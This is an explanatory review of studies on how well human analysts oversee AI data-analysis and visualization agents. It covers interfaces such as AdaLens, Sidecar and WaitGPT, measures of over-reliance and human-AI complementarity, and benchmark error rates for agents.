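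### From a vague metric to a regression

The designers asked two outside analysts to bring their own data and use AdaLens for about an hour each. The first analyst had a table of tweets with a column called *hot_degree*, whose meaning he didn't know, and he asked which other columns were related to it. The orchestrator proposed one plan for the numerical columns and another for the categorical and yes/no columns. He paused both plans to avoid using tokens while he read them, then terminated the second plan and launched the first.

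The summary identified the number of posts (*statuses_count*) as the strongest relation, followed by *media_count* and *followers_count*. He then used Create to ask for a way to calculate *hot_degree* from these three columns. The worker fitted a linear regression to their logarithms and reported an *R²* of 0.9466. The formula is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the actual value for tweet *i*, *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's prediction and *ȳ* is the average. The model's squared errors thus added up to about 5% of what they would have been if it had predicted the average every time. The analyst asked for a final report and finished there.

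The designers report no test on held-out data, meaning rows that the worker didn't use to fit the model. The worker could run one by fitting the regression to 80% of the tweets and calculating *R²* on the other 20%. A result near 0.95 would suggest that the formula also works for new tweets, while a much lower one would suggest that it had fitted peculiarities of the sample.

A random split might change little, because there are only three predictors and the table is large. Setting aside whole accounts would be a harder test, because the predictors appear to describe the account rather than the tweet, and a random split could put tweets from the same account in both parts. The worker would also have to choose the three columns again using only the fitting rows, since the original choice used all the data.

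Even a good result on new accounts wouldn't show how the platform calculates *hot_degree*. If the platform applied this formula to these three columns, *R²* should be almost exactly 1. The unexplained 5% of the variance might come from a different formula or from other columns, perhaps including the categorical ones in the thread the analyst terminated. He had a sensible reason to start with the numerical columns, but he never went back to the others. A reader of the final report would need to know this before treating the model as complete.

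The second analyst explored tracking data from a 2015 basketball game between the Cavaliers and the Warriors, without a particular question. In this session, at least, the agent followed his Ignore and Focus instructions. He applied Ignore to two columns of ball positions, and they disappeared from later steps. When he applied Focus to a summary about Andrew Bogut blocking LeBron James's shots, every plan in the next round was about the two players.

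He then applied Elaborate to an insight that these blocks were much more common in the first period than in the third, and AdaLens produced an explanation. But two players are unlikely to have more than a few such blocks in one game, so the difference may be due to chance, particularly since an agent that makes many comparisons will find some striking patterns by accident. Elaborate requests the mechanism and root causes of a finding, and would be safer if it first checked how many events the finding is based on.

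### What the user study measured

Twelve students with experience of data analysis and language models tried AdaLens on a dataset about school performance. They had a 15-minute introduction, then 15 minutes of set tasks and 10 minutes to explore freely. They rated the system 87.08 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which scores above 84.1 get the top grade. Nine completed the tasks using only the written instructions, and three needed extra help.

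The participants' behaviour during free exploration is more informative than the rating. Eleven of the 12 returned to earlier insights unprompted and examined the columns or evidence behind them. Nine used Focus or Elaborate to follow up something they had noticed, and five of those nine edited the generated request first. People will evidently use these features when they have just learned about them and have no other task. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether examining the evidence helps people catch them.

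All 12 said that AdaLens would support long analyses better than a chat, but the study had no comparison interface, so they were comparing it with chats they remembered. Two participants said that to steer the agent, they still had to keep up with it and understand the current state of the analysis. One of the outside analysts said it was easy to "get lost in the middle" when related results were far apart on the timeline. Both problems would probably get worse in a run that lasted hours. The designers call for comparative studies with longer runs in real work, and acknowledge that the interface depends on the quality of the summaries the models write.

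In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared two interfaces for reading long agent runs, although the runs were not data analyses of this kind. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how long it had spent on each part and which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, which separates the agent's reasoning, actions and files, they averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with a standard dashboard. One score of 50% accounts for part of the accuracy gap. A better layout can therefore make a run easier to read, but these runs had already finished, so participants didn't have to keep up with a working agent or decide when to step in.

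### What people do while the agent works

People have to watch an agent to keep up with it. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined waits for an agent of several seconds to a few minutes. They interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, most of whom used agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning hard to follow, and watching it often felt like a waste of time.

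Eleven of the 12 participants also switched to other work during waits, and seven used their phones or social media. They still had to monitor the agent, because it could finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Pu and colleagues describe this as divided monitoring, in which a person watches two tasks at once instead of setting one aside and returning to it later.

Sidecar is a second chat beside the agent's own. It can read the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the emerging work, but it can't change them. The user can ask it questions, try out ideas and prepare the next instruction. Below the chat, it lists possible directions and "decisions worth reviewing", choices the agent has made that the user never specified. The list is in small type and needs no response, because the people interviewed didn't want pop-ups telling them what to do.

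Sixteen people then made short videos or web applications, doing one task with Sidecar and one without. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both conditions.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
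| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| "I understood what the AI was doing" (median, 1–7) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" (median, 1–7) | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Participants stayed with the task much more and reported more mental effort. The differences in the last two rows, which matter most for oversight, were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.268 and 0.242), though with 16 people a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. In interviews, six participants said Sidecar helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one used this to step in when the agent was building the wrong game. But many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so time on the agent's tab is a poor measure of how closely someone is watching the agent.

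These were creative tasks with no single right answer, and even an irrelevant suggestion could prompt a good idea. In data analysis, an irrelevant suggestion is more likely to distract. A list of decisions the agent made without being asked should be more useful there, because the parcel manager needs to see entries such as "counted lateness from the revised date". The list's value depends on whether people recognise which decisions matter. One designer in the study dismissed suggestions about her application's algorithm because she had deliberately left such things to the agent. The parcel manager might skip the faulty join for the same reason.

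## How is effective oversight measured?

A person can enjoy using an agent, trust it and finish the task while missing every error in the result. Usability scores, such as the 87 out of 100 for AdaLens, measure how easy a system feels to use, and trust ratings measure an attitude. Task completion shows only that the work was finished, and a finished delivery report can still triple the number of parcels. The near-perfect test scores in the HiLSVA study also don't show whether people would catch an agent's errors, because the study had no planted errors.

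In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked on tasks that contained silent defects, and a high confidence rating was almost no help in determining whether they had resolved them. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Among the 43 failed tasks with a confidence rating, 34 had a rating of 4 or 5.

A new interface can raise confidence without improving judgement. The one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) did, and confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong output as correct. Measuring only confidence would have made the interface look successful. Trust has a similar problem. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), higher trust in a model's reasoning was correlated with lower detection of the errors in it. The correlation may partly arise because people who don't notice an error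 have no reason to lower their trust.

### Counting what the analyst accepts and rejects

A more direct approach is to give people outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong and record what they do with each. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice through behaviour. The two basic measures are

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}\qquad\text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

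Suppose the delivery agent reports 20 findings, five of them wrong, and the analyst reviews them all:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right findings | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong findings | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The analyst judges 16 of the 20 findings correctly, or 80%. Accepting every finding unread would have given 75%, so the review helped. However, the analyst accepts three of the five wrong findings, an over-reliance rate of 60%, and rejects one of the 15 correct findings, an under-reliance rate of 7%. Overall accuracy does not reflect this over-reliance because most of the findings are correct, so anyone who accepts nearly all of them will be right most of the time.

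A second analyst who accepts 11 of the 15 correct findings and none of the wrong ones also scores 80%. A manager about to cancel a carrier's contract would much prefer the second review because it let no wrong findings through.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss, and a simplified version of its method explains the first analyst's four misjudgements. The analyst rejected three findings. If all three had been errors, the analyst would have judged 18 findings correctly. Rejecting all five errors and nothing else would have given 20. So two of the misjudgements come from rejecting too few findings (reliance loss) and two from rejecting the wrong ones (discrimination loss). Telling the analyst how often the agent is wrong might reduce reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires better evidence about each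 finding, or more reason to examine it.

The full method judges the person against an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, not against perfection. If nothing in the interface or the data reveals the faulty join, even the ideal decision-maker would accept it, so the miss is due more to the design than to the analyst.

Acceptance counts also leave out what the person would have concluded without the agent. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. Suppose that, of the five questions the agent got wrong, the first analyst initially got three right, then switched to the agent's answer on one of them. The agent misled the analyst once. The other two accepted errors were on questions the analyst had also got wrong alone, and better calibrated trust would do little to prevent them.

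This procedure suits a doctor who looks at a scan before seeing the software's result. It suits analysis agents less well, since an analyst who has worked out 20 findings by hand hardly needs the agent. Researchers could ask analysts for a first answer to only a few questions, but answering them may lead analysts to notice problems in the data.

### Is the pair better than either alone?

The 80% shows that the analyst's review was better than no review. Complementarity is a stricter standard, under which the pair must beat both the analyst working alone and the agent working alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) credits the usual definition to Hemmer and colleagues:

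$$L(\text{pair})<\min\bigl(L(\text{analyst}),\,L(\text{agent})\bigr)$$

*L* is the loss, a number that goes up as the work gets worse. In the parcel company example, suppose the 15 right findings are all there is to find. Working alone for the same time, the analyst reports nine of them and one wrong finding. Each missed finding adds 1 point to *L*.

| Who does the work | Right findings missed | Wrong findings reported | Loss if a wrong finding costs 1 | Loss if a wrong finding costs 3 |
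|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Analyst alone | 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Both together | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The pair is complementary if the penalty for a wrong finding is 1 point, but the analyst does better alone if it is 3. In this example, the pair is complementary only when the penalty for a wrong finding is between 0.5 and 2.5 times the penalty for a missed one, and the study's data cannot determine what that ratio should be. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which is a good argument for setting the ratio by what the company would lose. Researchers should also set it before they see the results.

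For yes/no decisions, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision are each right. If the final decision follows the two judgements whenever they agree, their definitions imply two conditions. The pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than they overrule its right answers. The pair beats the person alone only if the AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it causes. If the analyst and the agent both wrongly assume that the scan table has one row per order, neither corrects the other, however careful the analyst is about everything else.

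Most experiments can't test complementarity because they never measure the AI by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results had an AI-only baseline. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where there was an AI-only baseline, the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, and results varied widely between experiments. The averages therefore can't predict how an analyst and a charting agent will do, but they show that a study without an AI-only baseline could easily report a success when the AI would have done better alone.

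### Five measures and a simulated analyst

Benchmarks for visualization agents have mostly scored the agent alone. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, propose five measures of the analyst and agent together. They consider one narrow form of collaboration, in which the agent proposes a chart, the analyst accepts, rejects or modifies it, and the system keeps these judgements for later sessions.

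| Measure | Question | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Does the pair beat each member alone? | Loss of the best chart the analyst endorsed |
| Intervention efficiency | How much human effort does it take? | Interventions needed to reach a target, and improvement per intervention |
| Appropriate reliance | Does the analyst accept the right proposals and keep the search broad? | Acceptance of good and bad proposals, and variety of charts tried |
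| Knowledge retention | Does the agent need less correction over time? | Interventions needed in later sessions |
| Agency | Does the analyst feel in control, trust the agent suitably and cope with the workload? | Questionnaires |

Software can calculate the first four from a log of who proposed, accepted and changed what, if someone supplies the right answers. Improvement per intervention is the fall in loss divided by the number of interventions. In the parcel example, if a wrong finding adds 3 points to the loss, the analyst's three rejections reduced the loss from 15 to 10, or by about 1.7 points each. The inverse is 0.6 interventions per point of improvement. But the analyst may also have spent an hour checking the 17 findings they accepted. Li and Nakahara's count leaves out that time because it includes only acts such as rejecting a chart or reordering its axes, so a study of oversight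 should record time as well.

Li and Nakahara tested the measures on public data from a semiconductor factory, covering 1,567 production runs, 104 of which failed. Of the 590 sensor readings, 272 remained after they removed columns that were mostly empty, barely changed or nearly duplicated another. The charts were parallel-coordinates plots, which give each sensor a vertical axis and draw each run as a line across them. The task was to choose a few axes that separate failures from successes, and with eight axes there are about 4.5 × 10²⁵ possible charts. Nobody knows what caused the failures, so they used eight sensors selected by a statistical procedure as the reference answer.

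The analyst was a program with three settings between 0 and 1: expertise (the share of the eight sensors it knew), reliance (its tendency to accept proposals) and exploration. For the main results, the agent was rule-based, not a language model, because the test ran to almost 5,000 sessions.

The simulated analyst and the agent did better together than either did alone in 26 of 75 combinations of settings (34.7%). The pair won in 14 of the 15 combinations where the analyst had no expertise and 12 of the 15 where the analyst knew a quarter of the answers, but in none where the analyst knew half or more. This pattern is partly built into the simulation, because an analyst who already knows the answers has little to gain from help. Li and Nakahara also found that the agent's tidy layouts made charts look better to the simulated analyst, which then stopped searching too early. Real analysts might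 well stop too early for the same reason.

The other measures responded as they should:

- Efficiency. The loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off after about eight interventions for the pair and six for the analyst alone. With random proposals it took 16, and the result was poor.
- Reliance. As the researchers raised the tendency to accept from 0 to 1, measured over-reliance rose from 0 to 1 and under-reliance fell from 1 to 0. This was clearest for an analyst with no expertise.
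- Retention. When the system kept the analyst's judgements, the interventions needed to reach the target fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When it discarded them, the number went from 1.95 to 2.47.

The comparison without memory was essential because each session used a later block of factory data, and the blocks contained between 11 and 44 failures. Without it, a fall in interventions could have meant that the later blocks were easier. Real people might also intervene less because they have stopped checking. Li and Nakahara's measure guards against this by requiring the same quality in each session, which is possible only with an answer key.

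The simulation shows that the measures can be trusted to register differences that the researchers built into it, but it provides no evidence about people, who may get tired, learn or stick to a first impression. The 34.7% also depends on which settings the researchers included. If they had tried only the two lowest levels of expertise, the same simulation would have given 87%.

The ranking also depends on how the score weighs different qualities of a chart. Under the original weights, the average loss was slightly lower for the analyst alone (0.456) than for the pair (0.468). Raising the combined weight of readability and scale from 0.40 to 0.60 put the pair ahead and increased its share of winning combinations to 67%. Replacing the rules with a language model didn't change the order of the combinations, but this check covered only three combinations and 15 sessions.

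### Outcome and process in Collaborative Gym

Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, did work with real people. In their test environment, a person and an agent share a workspace and can both act at any time. One of the three tasks is analysing a table of data. Two measures cover the outcome: the delivery rate, which is the share of sessions that produce a result within a limit on steps, and the quality of the results delivered. Two more cover the process: the person's satisfaction, and how evenly the two sides take the initiative. For two parties, this last measure is

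$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of initiative-taking messages that come from the person. *H* is 1 for an even split and 0 if one side takes all the initiative. It came to 0.74 for data analysis, about what a 79–21 split would give, and the formula gives the same value whichever side has the 79. It also can't distinguish checking from other kinds of initiative. In these sessions the agent wrote, ran and interpreted most of the code while people mainly posed new questions, which they could do without examining a single answer.

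Outcome scores also depend on who judges the results and how unfinished sessions are counted. In Shao and colleagues' study with real users, the joint result beat the autonomous agent's in 74% of 50 data analysis sessions. But users judged the results themselves, so an error that a user missed would not have lowered the score. A separate test used simulated users and scored results against reference answers. The best GPT-4o version of the collaborative agent averaged 0.434 on data analysis, against 0.408 for the autonomous one. These averages leave out sessions that produced no result, and the collaborative agent produced one in 89.1% of sessions, against 99.1% for the autonomous agent. Counting the missing results as zero reverses the order, with 0.387 for the collaborative agent and 0.404 for the autonomous one. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may finish more often. The study reports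 no results for people working without an agent, so it can't establish complementarity.

### What a study with people would need

To measure oversight, researchers need to know where the errors are. They could plant faults from real agent runs, such as a join that triples the parcel count, among correct findings. Participants should know, as any analyst does, that the agent can be wrong, but not that the study tests whether they catch its errors. They should also have to say what is wrong with anything they reject. Otherwise, someone who rejects the tripled count because they dislike the chart's colours will appear to have caught the faulty join.

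The number of errors also matters. If an analyst misses three out of five, a 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from about 23% to 88%. If they miss 30 out of 50, the interval narrows to between 46% and 72%. Showing the same five errors to ten people isn't equivalent to using 50 different errors, because the result could depend heavily on those five.

The study needs two baselines, analysts without the agent and the agent without an analyst, with the same data and deadline. Random assignment would help prevent the more skilled analysts from ending up in one group. To test a particular control, such as an approval step, another group should use the same agent without that control.

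Studies should put participants under time pressure similar to what they would face at work. Someone with a quiet hour and one report to review can check far more than an analyst with six reports due by noon, and Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Researchers should also record when each error is found, because finding the join error after the company has dropped the carrier is too late.

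A single-session study can't show what happens once people are used to the agent. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom tracked how reliance changes over time. A better study would run for several weeks and introduce some errors only after a long series of correct reports. If the agent remembers corrections, half the participants should use a version that doesn't, as in Li and Nakahara's simulation.

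Who takes part also matters. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often working on tasks unrelated to anything they knew. A student who has never seen the company's scan table has no reason to suspect that one order can fill three rows, while someone who has worked with it for years might notice at once that the totals are too high.

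## Do analysts catch the agent's errors?

Analysts often miss the agent's errors. Among the studies closest to visual analytics, one gives a usable rate. Its participants missed more than a third of the wrong analyses, even though they knew they had to judge whether the agent's analysis was right. In a 2026 study of programming, participants let through about three in five hidden defects. Neither figure is enough to estimate how many errors reach a finished report, because that also depends on how often the agent makes them.

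### How often do agents go wrong?

*SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 108 scientific visualization tasks, most written by experts in fields such as medicine and physics. Each task has one right picture or answer. The study compared five specialised agents with two general coding agents, Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (using GPT-5.2), and ran every task three times. The coding agents beat most of the specialised ones. The clearest exception was BioImage-Agent, which has tools for biological images. With GPT-5.2, it passed 79% of its runs, against 58% for Codex on the same tasks.

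These are the results for Codex, with the number of tasks in each group worked out from the reported rates:

| Type of task | Tasks | Runs that finished without an error message | Runs that passed | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scientific data (ParaView) | 48 | 95% | 77% | 52% |
| Molecules | 13 | 95% | 87% | 77% |
| Biological images | 11 | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Topology | 9 | 85% | 78% | 56% |
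| Identifying an unknown object | 27 | 93% | 40% | 19% |
| All | 108 | 92% | 67% | 45% |

About a quarter of the runs ended with neither an error message nor a valid result. Claude Code had similar results, finishing 90% of its runs and passing 63%. The standard for passing is fairly low, since it mainly requires valid output, such as a non-empty picture saved in the right place. On the ParaView tasks, Codex passed 77% of its runs but scored only 60 out of 100 on average.

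Some failures are easy to see, such as when Codex sometimes saved a screenshot of the whole program window instead of the image inside it. Others, such as missing streamlines, a badly extracted surface or the wrong colour mapping, are obvious only to someone who knows what the picture should look like. The widest gap is in the last group of tasks, where the agent loads an unlabelled scan, adjusts the rendering and works out what the object is. These tasks are the closest the benchmark comes to drawing a finding from a picture, and a wrong name for the object looks as complete as the right one.

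The results also varied from run to run. Codex passed 89 of the 108 tasks at least once but only 49 all three times, so on 40 tasks the same agent with the same instructions sometimes passed and sometimes failed. An analyst who finds the delivery report correct one Monday therefore can't assume that next Monday's will be correct too. Running the analysis twice and comparing the results would expose some of these failures, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

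A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored most of the pictures. In a separate check on 21 tasks, its scores correlated at 0.81 with those of visualization experts and differed from them by about 1.5 points out of 10 on average, so the overall pattern is probably reliable even if individual scores aren't. The tasks were easier than real work in that the researchers specified details such as the camera position and colours. They also left out any task with several reasonable answers, which would rule out a request like "show which region performs worst".

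Agents are no more reliable on ordinary business charts. *DV-World* has 260 tasks, adapted from problems that people posted on sites such as ExcelForum and Kaggle. The best scores were 40 out of 100 on spreadsheet charts and dashboards, 51 on adapting an existing chart to new data and requirements, and 40 on ambiguous requests that the agent had to clarify with a simulated user. The models tested included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on the spreadsheet tasks.

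The scores for making and adapting charts combine the charts' appearance and suitability with the accuracy of the underlying numbers, so a score of 40 doesn't mean that 60% of the charts were wrong. Accuracy alone is more informative. When Gemini 3 Pro made spreadsheet charts through an existing agent called SheetCopilot, 39% of the values in its tables matched the reference answers, compared with 31% for GPT-5.2.

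*DV-World* also tests whether agents can repair charts. Experts added common faults, such as an axis with a rigid scale, to 50 working spreadsheets, and the agent had to find and fix each one. With SheetCopilot, Gemini 3 Pro repaired 44% of the charts, and GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each repaired 36%. The marking was strict, because every required property had to match the original almost exactly. But the agents had an advantage over a normal reviewer, since they knew something was wrong. These figures are discouraging for an analyst who hopes to leave the checking to a second agent, at least for models of that generation. Newer ones probably do better on both benchmarks.

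### Checking the steps or checking the data

An analyst can check an analysis in two main ways. One is to go through the procedure by reading the code or an explanation of it. The other is to look at the data and compare the tables and totals with what they expect. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) studied how data analysts do this, using realistic questions and AI-made analyses. The analysts often relied on quick sanity checks of the data. They also needed to understand operations such as sums, averages and counts to tell whether the AI had grouped the data properly.

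At the parcel company, checking the result and reading the code catch different errors. Someone who knows that the northern region ships about 14,000 orders in a summer will be suspicious of a table with 40,000 rows, without reading any code. The name of the date column in the code shows that the agent used the revised delivery date, but a glance at the result won't, because a late rate of 3% looks as plausible as one of 5%. An analyst who checks only the result could catch the tripled parcels every time and never notice the wrong definition of "late".

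For *WaitGPT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people accustomed to analysing data with ChatGPT and watched some of them work. Seven rarely opened the code while ChatGPT was writing it. Six inspected it afterwards, especially when the finding was important. One, a data journalist, sometimes asked for an average he already roughly knew, to see whether ChatGPT's answer matched. Because participants chose which results to check, they might miss errors in analyses that seemed unimportant.

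That study, the 2023 one and the two systems described next all used models that are now several generations old. The agents' mistakes will have changed since then, and people's checking habits may have too, though probably less.

### Putting assumptions on display

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two interfaces that show an AI's assumptions as text the analyst can edit, and compared them with an ordinary chat:

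- In the chat version, the AI completes the whole task, and the analyst can then ask for changes.
- In the Stepwise version, the AI works on one step at a time. Each step has a list of assumptions followed by the code based on them, and the analyst can correct the assumptions before going on.
- In the Phasewise version, the AI covers the whole task in three phases. It first lists its assumptions, arranged around the relevant columns of the data, then gives a plan, then writes the code. The analyst can edit all three.

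Suppose the delivery agent writes, "Lateness is measured from the revised delivery date." In the Phasewise version, the analyst sees this before the agent writes any plan or code, and can change it in a few words. In the Stepwise version, the sentence appears next to the step that uses it, which makes its effect easier to judge, but by then the analyst has approved the earlier steps.

Neither version helps much if the AI lists the wrong assumptions. For the join, it might write that "the order number links the two tables", which an analyst would rightly accept. But the error comes from assuming that each order appears only once in the scan table, and an AI that hasn't identified that assumption won't list it.

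Kazemitabaar and colleagues first interviewed or observed 15 people, who had serious difficulty verifying and steering AI-made analyses. They then had 18 people try two new interfaces and a chat interface. Participants reported significantly more control with the new interfaces than with the chat, but this result does not show whether they detected more errors.

### Drawing the code as a diagram

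WaitGPT turns the agent's code into a flow diagram as the agent writes it. The software recognises common operations in the Python code, such as filtering, sorting, grouping and merging tables, and draws a box for each with its main settings. It runs the code piece by piece and records how many rows and columns the table has after each operation. A small grid represents the table and moves from box to box, growing or shrinking with the data.

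The user can click on a box to see the table at that point, change a setting in the box, or ask the model about that operation. After a change, the edited code runs, so the agent doesn't have to write a new analysis. In a scenario invented by the researchers, a lecturer merges a table of students with a table of their marks and sees the grid shrink when it shouldn't. She changes the merge to match on student IDs and runs it again. At the parcel company, the same grid would grow at the join, and the analyst might wonder why there are more rows than orders.

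Xie and colleagues tested the diagram with 12 postgraduates, who judged ten short analyses of salary and flight data. Six of the ten contained a mistake, and the mistakes were the same for everyone because the researchers had fixed the prompts and the model's first replies. Participants did half of the analyses with the diagram and half with a plain version that showed only commented code. Each analysis therefore had six judges with the diagram and six without. For the six faulty analyses, the numbers who correctly said that something was wrong were:

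| The model's mistake | With the diagram | With code only |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers as if they were text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Didn't remove duplicates (salary data) | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Didn't remove duplicates (flight data) | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Combined values in the wrong way | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
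| All | 24 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The diagram raised the detection rate from 58% to 67%. With so few judgements, three more detections could easily be chance, and all three come from the mistake in the first row. On the other five mistakes, participants caught 19 of 30 in each condition. They wrongly rejected only one of the 48 correct analyses they judged, and that was in the plain version. Participants missed errors because they accepted too much, and hardly ever because they were unsure and guessed.

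The first row gives an error that the diagram helps analysts catch. When salaries are stored as text, sorting ranks 9,000 above 10,000 because 9 comes after 1. The error is hard to see in the code, where the sort command looks normal, but easy to see in the table. Xie and colleagues attribute the high success rate on this error to the table being easy to open.

Four of the other mistakes are omissions, in which the model should have filtered, grouped or removed duplicates but didn't. The diagram has no box for an operation that the code doesn't contain, so the analyst has to know what is missing. Participants caught 14 of 24 omissions with the diagram and the same number without it. In one case, the question was about the ten best-paid current employees, and the model didn't exclude people on leave. The code ran properly and the list looked reasonable. A careful reader could disagree with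 the researchers about whether someone on leave is a current employee, so some of the participants who "missed" this error may have read the request differently.

The two duplicate errors are the most similar to the tripled parcels, because they also lead to counting something more than once. Participants caught these errors 13 times out of 24. The tripled parcels might be a little easier to catch with the diagram, since the faulty join adds rows and the grid would visibly grow, whereas duplicates already in the data leave it unchanged.

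The diagram didn't save time overall. Judgements on the ten analyses averaged 141 seconds with it and 136 seconds without. But it cut the time for the sorting mistake from 137 seconds to 66.

Participants' opinions of the diagram were far more favourable than these numbers. They rated the work as much less mentally demanding with it, and 10 of the 12 reported more confidence in the correctness of the analysis. Xie and colleagues conclude that the diagram improved error detection as well as confidence. The evidence for greater confidence is strong, but the evidence for better detection is limited to one mistake out of six.

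Even the 67% rate may be higher than analysts would reach at work. The participants' only task was to decide whether each analysis was free of errors, and more than half of the analyses contained mistakes. The researchers had also prompted them to look at the diagram. An analyst who wants an answer for a meeting has none of these reminders to check for errors.

Later systems have taken up the idea of a shared diagram. Bai, Huang and Li demonstrate BobFlow, in which the agent works through a dataflow, a chain of connected operations, instead of a script. They argue that chats hide the intermediate steps and scripts bury them in detail. The analyst and the agent share the dataflow, so the system doesn't need to translate code into a picture. The omissions in the WaitGPT study are a reason for caution here too, because analysts can't see a step that the agent left out of the dataflow.

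### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a more recent study, from programming, in which 36 participants each completed six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two of the tasks. On two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. On the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement but passed all the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

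The study counted a silent defect as resolved only if the participant noticed it and the final code no longer contained it, which matches the definition of effective oversight. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, or 39% overall.

Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. This feedback may explain the improvement, but so may their extra practice with the agent and the interface. The study can't separate the two because no group did the second round without feedback. A company could still try something similar at little cost by showing analysts which of last month's approved reports turned out to be wrong.

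The type of defect mattered at least as much as the round. In a task called Billing, the agent had to turn a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges into a running total, which is close to what an analysis agent does. People resolved 75% of the defects in that task, but only 8% in one called Conflicts. There were only about a dozen attempts at each, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the gap is wide enough that a detection rate measured on one set of tasks is hard to apply to others.

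A visible failure seemed to put people on guard for a short time. When the silent defect came immediately after a task with failed checks, they resolved 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap in results remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, people did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). If the effect is real, an analyst who has just caught an obvious mistake by the agent will probably check the next chart closely and the one after that much less closely.

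People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. The time for resolved defects includes fixing them, so the difference doesn't prove that spending more time leads to more detection. The resolved tasks also had a larger share of time without typing (62% against 43%), which fits with people stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would miss a defect.

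Asking people how carefully they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants resolved only one of their two silent defects, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they resolved. The ratings came after the task, so finding a defect may have made people feel thorough. They were also informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since someone who always gives themselves a five isn't necessarily more careful than someone who gives a three.

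### Do experts catch more?

The programming study is the only one of these with figures for different levels of skill. Participants rated their own ability in Python:

| Self-rated skill | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

The trend is statistically significant, but the groups were small. The beginners' 17% is two defects out of 12, and one more would have made it 25%. Even advanced programmers left more than 40% of the silent defects in place, although the functions were short and they could easily have written them themselves.

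Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who regularly gave agents multi-step tasks were no more thorough and resolved no more defects than people who seldom did. This suggests that employers choosing who should review an agent's output would do better to look for skill in the underlying work than familiarity with agents. However, with 36 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit of familiarity.

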